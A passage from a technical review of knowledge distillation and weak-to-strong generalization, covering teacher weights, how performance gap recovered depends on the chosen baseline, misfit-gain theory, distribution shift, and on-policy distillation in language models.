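At λ = 1, the student's perplexity ended up close to its teacher's every time, as expected from the minimum of the pure-matching loss. The student started from random weights, so it had no earlier training to forget, and the limit set by the teacher's quality was enough alone to make it worse.

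With the 50-billion-token teacher, the student's perplexity ended about 97% of the way from the baseline's to the teacher's. Roth and colleagues' trained students typically lost only about 17% of their lead in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that a trained student's starting point protects it for a while. The student risks forgetting what it learned earlier, but a short run leaves much of that learning in place. By contrast, an untrained student at λ = 1 learns only from the teacher.

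A student can still outperform its teacher, as the students of the three weakest teachers in the table did by a small margin. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Part of the teacher's error is random noise from its own training. A student that starts from zero learns the strongest patterns in the data first and hardly learns the weakest ones before training ends. If much of the noise is in those weak patterns, the student filters it out and beats its teacher. It can't remove errors in the strong patterns this way, and it may still be worse than a student trained on true labels.

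### What a small teacher weight can and cannot do

Ten of the 24 teachers had a worse in-domain perplexity than the baseline student. Even with the best λ, only five of these ten improved the student's in-domain perplexity, but seven improved its accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. For all ten, the best λ for in-domain perplexity was 0.2, the lowest value above zero that Lu and Liu tried. A lower weight might have reduced or removed the remaining degradation, so a search for a weak teacher's best λ should include values such as 0.05 and 0.1.

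The small gains in accuracy may partly reflect luck, because Lu and Liu picked the best of six values of λ for each measure using the same tests on which they report the gains. When they chose one λ per teacher for all the measures, the pattern was similar, but some gains shrank. For example, with the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain in accuracy fell from 0.7% to 0.1%.

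The mixed target may explain why in-domain perplexity was the hardest measure to improve. Many tokens can follow the same words, and each label records only the one that did. Averaged over enough text, the labels approach the true frequencies, and the mixed target approaches (1 − λ) times those frequencies plus λ times the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned this mixture perfectly would predict worse than one that learned the true frequencies. A weaker teacher can therefore improve in-domain perplexity only while the student has not fully learned the mixture. It may help then because its probabilities are less erratic than single observed tokens.

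If so, the benefit should shrink as training gets longer. Lu and Liu repeated the experiment with 300 billion tokens for the student, its teacher and the baseline, using λ = 0.2. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher worsened in-domain perplexity by 0.8%, compared with 0.3% at 50 billion tokens, and the accuracy gain fell from 0.7% to 0.3%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small and come from single runs.

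The same teachers posed a greater risk to a larger student. The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter student, with every model trained on 50 billion tokens. Positive numbers are improvements over the baseline, and each result uses the best λ. The best λ was 0.2 for the three smaller teachers, except that the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher did best on other text at 0.4.

| Teacher's parameters | In-domain perplexity | Perplexity on other text | Multiple-choice accuracy |
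|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7 billion | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8 billion | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8 billion | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

All three weaker teachers made the student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on, but better on average at predicting other text. An engineer who checked only the validation loss would reject all three and miss the improvement on other text. The choice of teacher and λ therefore has to depend on what the model is for.

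Lu and Liu also looked at individual tokens, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the weakest teacher. They sorted tokens by whether the teacher, the baseline student, both or neither ranked the true next token among the ten most likely. Only the teacher did so for about 2% to 5% of tokens, and only the baseline for 2% to 4%. The distilled student's perplexity was 30% to 40% better than the baseline's on the first group and 55% to 65% worse on the second. In their account, a small λ helps because it limits the damage on tokens where only the teacher is wrong.

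These figures probably overstate the teacher's influence. Lu and Liu defined the groups by the baseline's own successes and failures, so almost any other model would look worse than the baseline where the baseline succeeded and better where it failed. A second student trained on labels alone from a different random start would show how much of the change is due to the teacher.

They reject label smoothing as an explanation for their gains. Distillation at the best λ barely helped on tokens that the baseline predicted confidently, but improved perplexity by roughly 4% to 12% on the most uncertain ones. They argue that label smoothing should do the opposite because it mainly corrects overconfidence. They calculated that pattern from a formula rather than by training a model with label smoothing, so their evidence is less direct than Yuan and colleagues' test with an artificial teacher. Distillation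 may help for different reasons in small image classifiers that train many times on the same photographs and in language models that see each text once.

Other advice on λ assumes a better teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), also about language-model pretraining, finds that the student's loss hardly changes for λ above 0.5 and recommends λ = 1 as a reliable default, except with particularly weak teachers, where lower values did better. Lu and Liu found that some mixture beat λ = 1 with almost every teacher, but the difference was small for the strongest and very large for the weakest. The λ = 1 default from compression recipes is therefore a poor choice with a weaker teacher.

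### How weak is too weak

Furlanello and colleagues gave an early indication of how weak a useful teacher can be. They trained the same DenseNet with four weaker Wide-ResNet teachers, apparently without true labels in the loss. The DenseNet's error on CIFAR-100 was 17.69% when it trained on labels alone.

| Teacher's error | Teacher's deficit against the label-trained student | Student's error | Change in student's accuracy |
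|---|---|---|---|
| 19.08% | 1.4 points | 16.79% | +0.9 points |
| 20.88% | 3.2 points | 17.52% | +0.2 points |
| 25.32% | 7.6 points | 18.49% | −0.8 points |
| 30.05% | 12.4 points | 24.93% | −7.2 points |

All four students beat their teachers, but only the two with the best teachers beat the label-trained network. The break-even point was between 3 and 8 points. Much weaker teachers could still help when the loss included true labels, as Yuan and colleagues' barely trained networks did. The cutoff depends on the teacher weight and on how well the student would have done without the teacher.

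*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* looks for the range in which a weaker teacher speeds up training. The label loss keeps its full weight throughout, while the teacher's term is used only early on. The teacher's weight rises, holds steady and then decays, and it drops to zero permanently once the student has matched or beaten the teacher on two validation checks in a row. The paper reports that teachers are useful when their accuracy is up to 15% below what the student would reach alone.

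In the best case, a ResNet-50 learning ImageNet with the Muon optimizer reached 65% accuracy in 4 epochs instead of 19 with the help of a ResNet-18 that scored 70.73%. With the more common SGD, the same teacher helped the student reach 65% only 1.62 times as fast as it did alone. A much weaker teacher, MobileNetV3-S, nearly doubled the time needed, from 19 epochs to 37. The student became more similar to this teacher, but the teacher spread its probability over many classes and so gave little guidance.

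An object detection experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because it kept the designs of both models fixed and used teachers from three stages of training. Without a teacher, the student needed 10 epochs to reach the target score of 20 on AP50, which measures how well a model finds and names objects. It needed 9 epochs with an early teacher that scored about 12.8, 6 with a middle one at about 19.5, and 9 with a late one at about 26.2. The middle teacher's score was slightly below the student's best score without a teacher, 22.55.

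The speedup came with little gain in accuracy. Across 11 image classification runs, the student's best accuracy changed by −0.57 to +0.61 points, with seven gains, three losses and one tie.

In all of these classification runs, the target accuracy was below the teacher's own, so the teacher was the better model during the part of training that the speedup measures. ResNet-18 was weaker than the finished ResNet-50 but stronger than the ResNet-50 that had not yet reached 65%. The stopping rule limits distillation to roughly the period when the teacher is better. If an engineer applied it to a student already better than its teacher, it would switch distillation off after the second validation check.

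## Choosing the baseline: students that outperform their weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned strong pretrained language models using only labels from weaker teachers, which they call supervisors, and the students almost always became more accurate than their teachers. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. Roth and colleagues trained image classifiers in much the same way, and 14 of the 15 students with weaker teachers lost accuracy on the full ImageNet data. These results are compatible because they use different baselines. Burns and colleagues compared the trained student with its teacher, while Roth and colleagues compared it with the same student before training.

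### Three baselines

An engineer can compare a student's final accuracy with its supervisor's, with its own before training, or with what it would have reached by training on true labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, and the student scores 84% before training and 82% afterwards but would have reached 86% with true labels. The trained student is 2 points better than its supervisor, 2 points worse than it was before training, and 4 points worse than it would have been with true labels.

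Burns and colleagues summarise such runs with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

In the example, this is (82 − 80) / (86 − 80), or 33%. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 100% if it does as well as it would when trained on true labels, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. The formula does not include the student's accuracy before training, so the PGR would still be 33% if the student had started at 60%.

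A run can therefore have a high PGR and still make the student worse. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the student that lost the most accuracy was ConvNeXt, which fell from 84.57% to 83.00% with a teacher at 79.09%. ConvNeXt was originally trained on the true ImageNet labels, so its starting accuracy is a reasonable estimate for the true-label term, which gives a PGR of 71%. On the same assumption, all 14 students that lost accuracy have PGRs between 67% and 92%.

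*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports all the figures needed for the three comparisons, averaged over 180 runs with language models. The "weak" supervisors were smaller than the students, but they had already trained on the task and were usually more accurate than the students at the start, by 4.1 points on average. The students' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points, so on average they also finished above their supervisors.

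In some experiments, the student has no earlier accuracy to lose. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise DINO ViT-B/8, a network that had learned from images without labels. They froze DINO and trained only a new output layer on AlexNet's labels. Before this training, the student had useful internal features but could not classify images into categories.

| Run | Supervisor | Student before | Student after | Student with true labels | PGR |
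|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 180 language-model runs | 79.2% | 75.1% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 46% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 taught by AlexNet | 56.6% | No classifier | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |
| ConvNeXt taught by CoaT-lite-mini | 79.09% | 84.57% | 83.00% | About 84.57% | 71% |

The run with the highest PGR is the only one that harmed its student. If the goal is to improve a finished model, the baseline should be that model's accuracy before training. The supervisor's accuracy is the right baseline when the student cannot yet do the task and the alternative is to use the supervisor itself.

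### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

The language models in Burns and colleagues' main experiments came from the GPT-4 family and had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to measure the ceiling performance used to calculate the PGR.

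They used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, which they converted into yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. On these, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities, which is naive distillation at a temperature of 1. For chess, the student learned to reproduce the supervisor's choice of best next move in 50,000 puzzles. For reward modeling, it learned to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, using data collected for ChatGPT.

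On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst in reward modeling, where the PGR was about 10% and almost never above 20%.

The chess experiments also include the student's score before fine-tuning. The models had seen chess games in pretraining and could already solve some of the puzzles. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of some students with much weaker supervisors.

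Weak labels may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models' average score across all puzzles rose, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also tried putting a few examples with the supervisor's labels in the student's prompt, without changing its weights. For the largest students, this worked about as well as naive fine-tuning, or better. These models evidently already had much of the ability the tasks required, so a large part of their lead over the supervisor did not require fine-tuning.

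### Signs of imitation

The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not seen any example twice by then, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

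Stopping training at the best point would have avoided some of the damage. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. For reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues do not count this as a valid method because the experiment assumes that nobody has true labels, but an engineer who has even a small set of them can use it.

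Agreement between the models is another sign of imitation. The students typically gave the same answer as their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. With two possible answers, it is easy to calculate how many. If the supervisor's accuracy is s, the student's is t and they agree on a share a of the inputs, then

shared errors = (1 + a − s − t) / 2

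Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student on 76%, and they agree on 84%. They are then both wrong on 19% of inputs, so the student repeats nearly two-thirds of the supervisor's mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 7%.

The naive loss is lowest when the student fully imitates its supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that unlimited training data should therefore lead to full imitation and a PGR of zero, so the gains they observed depended on limited training. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues compare this with Stanton and colleagues' findings on fidelity.

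Training on weak labels can improve a student's internal features more than its answers. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the original models' features, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. After they fine-tuned the models on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way reached 78%, noticeably better than the fine-tuned models' own answers. Full fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%. If some true labels are available, refitting the last layer on them after weak training may therefore remove part of what the student copied from its supervisor.

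### Reinforcing the student's own answers

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. With λ as the teacher weight, the target for each input becomes

λ · supervisor's probabilities + (1 − λ) · student's current answer

The student's answer is a hard label, with probability 1 for one option and 0 for the other. For the largest students, λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.25 over the first fifth of training. If the student is right and the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the target for that answer once λ reaches 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80.

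This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mostly because it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than naive training, and on some datasets it did not help or was harmful.

The method needs a capable student because its target includes the student's own answers. Once λ falls below 0.5, about 13% of the way through training, the student's current answer always has the larger share of the target, so training reinforces the student's remaining mistakes along with its correct answers. Roth and colleagues' repair avoids part of this risk by using a frozen copy of the original student, so an answer that changes during training does not become its own target.

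The method also requires a rough idea of how often each answer is correct. The researchers balanced their datasets and treated exactly half of each batch as "yes" answers. This is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

They tried several other ways to regularize the student, including stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the weights over training, and found no significant improvement. Weight averaging had helped Roth and colleagues' students considerably, but those students were already good at the task, and a student that has not yet learned the task gains less from staying close to its starting weights.

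### Random and systematic errors

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong at random on 30% of them. In any large group of similar questions, about 70% of its labels are right, so the majority label is right. A student that learns the pattern for each group will give the right answer a probability of about 0.7 and choose it every time, so its accuracy could approach 100%.

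This requires enough data for the errors to average out. With only 11 similar questions, the majority label is still wrong about 8% of the time. The student must also avoid memorising individual labels, or it will reproduce the random errors on the training questions.

Now suppose that another supervisor is also right on 70% of questions, but its errors all fall on the longest 30%. The majority label for these long questions is then always wrong. A student that can recognise long questions will learn to answer them incorrectly. More data will reinforce these errors, and the student's accuracy will approach 70%.

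Burns and colleagues tested both extremes with a simple linear classifier on science questions. First, they gave the supervisor only some of the student's input features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it improved little on them. When they instead flipped true labels at random to match that supervisor's accuracy, the student did far better than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a reproducible supervisor, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the noise and kept the systematic errors.

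When the comparison was repeated with full language models, again with label accuracy held constant, the PGR varied widely with the type of error. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than errors from a real weak model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell to 0.2% with naive training and to about 5% with the confidence loss. Human supervision could lead to the same problem because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for a future model to predict than a smaller network's mistakes are for today's models.

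### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the same idea for models that predict numbers. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and define the misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student and its supervisor. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

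The student's error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit between them. For example, suppose the true value is 1 on each of two inputs, and the student can only give both inputs the same value. The supervisor gives 1.5 and 0.9. The student's closest match is 1.2 on both, which leaves a misfit of 0.09. The supervisor's error is 0.13 and the student's is 0.04, so the gain is also 0.09. If the supervisor had given 1.2 on both inputs, the student would have copied it and gained nothing.

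The proof is short. Write y for the truth, w for the supervisor's output and s for the student's. Averaged over the inputs,

(w − y)² = (s − y)² + (w − s)² + 2 · (w − s) · (s − y)

The first three terms are the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit. If the average of the last term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. But the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can get, so the average cannot be negative, and the inequality follows.

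This argument assumes that the student reaches the minimum of the squared loss, that it can represent the truth, and that any blend of two possible students is also a possible student, which holds when training changes only a final linear layer. The theorem does not involve the student's accuracy before training, so a student that starts out better than its supervisor could still get worse.

A student that disagrees with its supervisor has not necessarily improved. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one instead, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy relative to its supervisor. In this case, the student could not represent the truth well enough.

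They also suggest choosing between students trained by different supervisors by picking the one with the smallest supervisor's error minus misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. However, it needs an estimate of each supervisor's true error, and the inequality held only roughly. The chosen student's actual error was 1.07, above the formula's upper limit of 0.90.

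Work from 2025 extends the result to classification, but not to the usual distillation loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar inequality when training minimises the reverse form, KL(student ‖ teacher). For realistic classifiers, their student averages the outputs of many final layers, for example 100, and the guarantee has an error term that shrinks as more layers are added. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) replaces the assumptions about blending students and representing the truth with the condition that the student approaches a certain average of possible teachers. It proves that a sufficiently large student meets this condition for one type of regression.

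### What pretraining contributes

Theory from 2026 focuses more on the student's starting point. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model that must find one correct direction in a space with very many dimensions. They prove that a student starting in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with true labels, if the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If pretraining has already placed the student near the correct direction, it can improve until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress.

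In their simulations, students with a good start quickly overtook the supervisor and then slowly drifted back towards its level of error. Students with a poor start never overtook it. The drift resembles the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training.

Yao and colleagues then tested 154 pretraining checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. For each, they froze the network and trained a new output layer on a smaller model's judgments of which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the smaller model, but later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off. The easier it was for a linear classifier to detect helpfulness or harmlessness from a checkpoint's internal features, the better the student performed, with an R² of about 0.90 in one setting.

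Pretraining is not always essential, though they describe it that way. Furlanello and colleagues' image networks had no pretraining and still outperformed their weaker teachers. Pretraining seems to matter most when the task is too hard to learn from the weak labels alone.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) ask whether a student can learn from a weak supervisor without forgetting its other abilities. They study a two-layer network in which separate groups of neurons handle separate tasks. They prove that weak-to-strong training can teach the target task and preserve the others, as long as those other tasks have enough neurons. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the correct target causes catastrophic forgetting of tasks that resemble the new one.

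In that comparison, the weak-to-strong method trains almost entirely on inputs relevant to the target task, and it transforms the supervisor's outputs before using them. Ordinary fine-tuning in the proof has neither feature. These features could explain the advantage, and an engineer could apply both with true labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are safer than true ones.

### Predicting the gain from similarity

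The misfit is known only after training. Goel and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts the gain beforehand, and used how similar the two models' mistakes are. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If the models actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

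The experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Training used the confidence loss, so these are not results for naive distillation. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

Much of this relationship reflects the difference in accuracy between the models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity is useful for ranking possible supervisors, but it doesn't reliably predict the result of a single run.

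A dissimilar supervisor is useful because it can correctly answer some questions that the student cannot. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but a student trained on true labels got wrong. The weakly trained student got 42.2% of these right, so it must have learned something from the supervisor that the other student had not learned from true labels. The accuracy reached with true labels is therefore not a strict ceiling, and PGR can exceed 100%.

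Such gains may become harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Overfitting in mathematics

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with written solutions to mathematics problems. The supervisor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, and the student was the pretrained Llama 3 70B. Naive training gave a PGR of 36% on MATH (competition problems) but only 7% on GSM8K (school-level problems).

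They attribute the poor results to students learning the supervisor's wrong solutions. To remove some of these, they had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems on which its answers were consistent enough. On GSM8K, this raised the PGR to 99%.

The drawback of strict filtering was that the remaining problems were easier. On MATH, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and filtering beyond a certain point made the students worse. Shi and colleagues therefore used the newly trained student to solve the discarded problems, kept its consistent answers, and trained the original strong model again on both sets. The best PGR was about 121% on each benchmark, so weak labels produced better students than the true solutions did.

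These percentages exaggerate the differences. The published GSM8K figures imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the student trained on true solutions about 80.4%, a gap of only 5.6 points. Naive training improved on the supervisor by 0.4 points, and the best method improved on it by 6.7. With 1,319 test problems, a single score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, or about 20 percentage points of PGR. The improvement from filtering is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between 99% and 121% is not. The highest figures also come from the best of several filtering thresholds.

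### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had the supervisor label a different kind. They trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. A DINO ViT-B/8 student learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

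Results were also poor when the shift came from real differences in how people had collected the images. The next table shows accuracy with naive training, averaged over ten runs.

| Images to label | Supervisor | Student | Student with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
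| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student reached far higher accuracy on all three shifted datasets when trained on true labels than on weak ones, so its features could support that accuracy. The weak labels probably fell short because a supervisor's errors are more systematic on unfamiliar data. If a new camera makes one species look like another, for example, the supervisor will mislabel that species repeatedly, and the student can learn the mistake.

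Newer language models did better. With product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, Llama 3.1 8B still outperformed its 1-billion-parameter supervisor, but its PGR was 11%, compared with 31% for familiar reviewers. The PGR for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student was 30% with unfamiliar reviewers and 53% with familiar ones. The runs with unfamiliar reviewers had more training examples, so the real effect of the shift may be larger.

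Using several supervisors recovered some of the loss. Jeon and colleagues trained three copies of AlexNet from different random starts and averaged their predictions, which raised the mean PGR on the three shifted image datasets from 1.8% to 10.4%. Learning how much weight to give each supervisor during training raised it to 16.1%. Averaging cancels mistakes that only one supervisor makes, but leaves those that all three share.

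## Distilling language models on the teacher's text or on the student's own

Most of the supervisors in the previous section gave one short answer to each question. A language model more often writes out its reasoning before the answer, and a student trained on that text learns the reasoning and wording too. The two main ways to distil on text differ in whether the teacher or the student writes it.

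### Two ways to train on text

The simpler way is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text. An engineer has the teacher answer a set of prompts, then trains the student to predict each token of those answers from the tokens before it. For one answer, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote at position t and q is the student's probability for it. The engineer needs only the text, so this works even with a commercial model whose probabilities are secret.

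Each token in the teacher's text acts as a label with probability 1. Over a very large number of answers, the average of these labels approaches the teacher's probabilities, and the loss becomes KL(teacher ‖ student) over whole answers plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher, as in naive distillation.

One drawback of training on the teacher's text is that the student is trained only to continue that text, but in use it has to continue its own. If each token it writes has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would never write, about 63% of its answers will contain at least one such token by the 100th, and the training data contain no examples of how to continue after it.

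On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the text. For each prompt, the student produces an answer. The engineer then runs the teacher over that same answer to get the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position, and adjusts the student's probabilities towards them. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. If qₜ stands for the student's probabilities at position t and pₜ for the teacher's, the loss is

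L = average over the student's answers of Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

This is the reverse form of the divergence, with no true labels.

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so engineers often compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for only the student's k most likely tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the student gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.02 and puts 0.97 on a third. With k = 2, the teacher's rescaled probabilities are 0.33 and 0.67. Training then moves the student towards its own second choice and ignores the token the teacher rates most likely. A larger k makes such omissions rarer.

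Full training ends in the same place whether the teacher or the student writes the text. The student's text determines which positions training corrects, but the corrections still move the student toward the teacher's predictions. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that the per-token divergences sum exactly to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. This is because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up. The divergence is zero only when the student writes every possible answer exactly as often as the teacher does.

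The damage may come more slowly, because the reverse form moves a confident student slowly and training starts from text the student already writes. The divergence from the starting model, which Shenfeld and colleagues linked to forgetting, is also small early in such a run.

### Style and reasoning habits

A worked solution to a mathematics problem may be 500 tokens long, with the final answer in the last few. The loss counts every token, so much of what the student learns is phrasing, layout, the order of steps and how often to check the work. An image classifier has no comparable style to learn, because its teacher outputs only one set of probabilities for each image.

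Students pick up a teacher's stylistic habits even when they write the text themselves. Park and colleagues measured 101 stylistic features in answers to competition problems, grouped into connectives, modality (words such as "might" and "must"), grammar, punctuation, and sentence and paragraph structure. After 150 updates of on-policy distillation, the student's style in all five groups was closer to its teacher's than to that of the same student trained with rewards alone.

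How a teacher reasons may matter more than whether it can solve the training problems. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) paired two small students with two kinds of teacher, one from the same training recipe as the student and one with further training. The students trained separately on problems that both teachers solved and problems that both failed. On-policy distillation from the further-trained teacher worked even when that teacher could solve none of the training problems, and the gains were slightly larger than when it could solve them. The same-recipe teacher brought no real benefit even when it solved all of them.

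With image classifiers, a teacher's accuracy on the transfer set helps predict how many errors the student will inherit. In on-policy distillation, however, the teacher never writes answers, so the student can't copy them directly. An engineer still needs to know how good the teacher is, but its score on the training prompts may be a poor guide.

### Chat training that harms mathematics

If students copy reasoning habits, training on ordinary conversation could make them worse at mathematics. Researchers tested this in 2026 with models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. They trained each student on another model's answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat prompts. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

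The students then answered 200 questions from each of four tests. Scores mostly held up on MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, some students did much worse, while others lost little. With 200 questions, a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so these tests could easily miss a small loss but not a large one.

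The losses grew with the difficulty of the MATH-500 problems. A change in how the student reasons would do most of its harm on hard mathematics problems, because they need a long chain of reasoning, whereas an MMLU answer is a single token. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

Qwen students lost accuracy even after training on text from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. A line fitted to all the pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good. A teacher's weakness might still contribute, because the student could learn to imitate the level of ability shown in the chat answers. But much of the apparent link between the teacher's ability and the student's loss came from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and harmful as teachers. Without them, the correlation fell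 to 0.389.

The researchers rejected two other explanations. The first was that training on text to which the student assigns low probability changes its weights erratically. But the perplexity of the teacher's text predicted the loss only weakly, and training on lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than training on chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. The second was that training in effect adds noise to the weights, which should damage the model in every context. The researchers trained students on both their own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's, labelled "mode B". Mathematics scores fell only when the prompt named mode B.

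The researchers tentatively suggest that the student adopts an unfamiliar reasoning style and reasons badly in it. Qwen models usually set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. When the researchers started a damaged Qwen student's solution with some text from the original model, its accuracy rose faster than a Llama model's did with the same help. Qwen3 models that can reason before they answer kept their ability if they were trained only on the answers and not on the reasoning.

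Other results fit this explanation less well. Putting examples of the teacher's writing in the training prompts, so that the student would associate the style with those prompts, protected some students but not others. Training a model on its own answers written in a pirate's voice did almost no harm except on IFEval, although that style must have been unfamiliar too. If the explanation is right, the damage presumably comes more from changes in how the model breaks down a problem and checks its work than from changes in vocabulary.

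The strongest evidence came from repairing the damage. After students had trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama's text, the researchers briefly trained them on chat answers that the same students had written before the Llama training. Most of the students quickly regained their original math scores, although the chat answers were unrelated to the tests.

Recovery was not always complete. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the same repair fully restored the Qwen students but only partly restored a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Reward-based training on olympiad problems helped often but not consistently. Allowing a damaged Qwen student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed but did not close its gap with the original model.

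### Hidden and erased ability

A low score after distillation does not show that training erased an ability, because the student may only have stopped using it. If a few chat answers restore a student's ability to solve olympiad problems, the ability must have survived in the weights, because a few chat answers cannot teach it.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a test that separates the two cases. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

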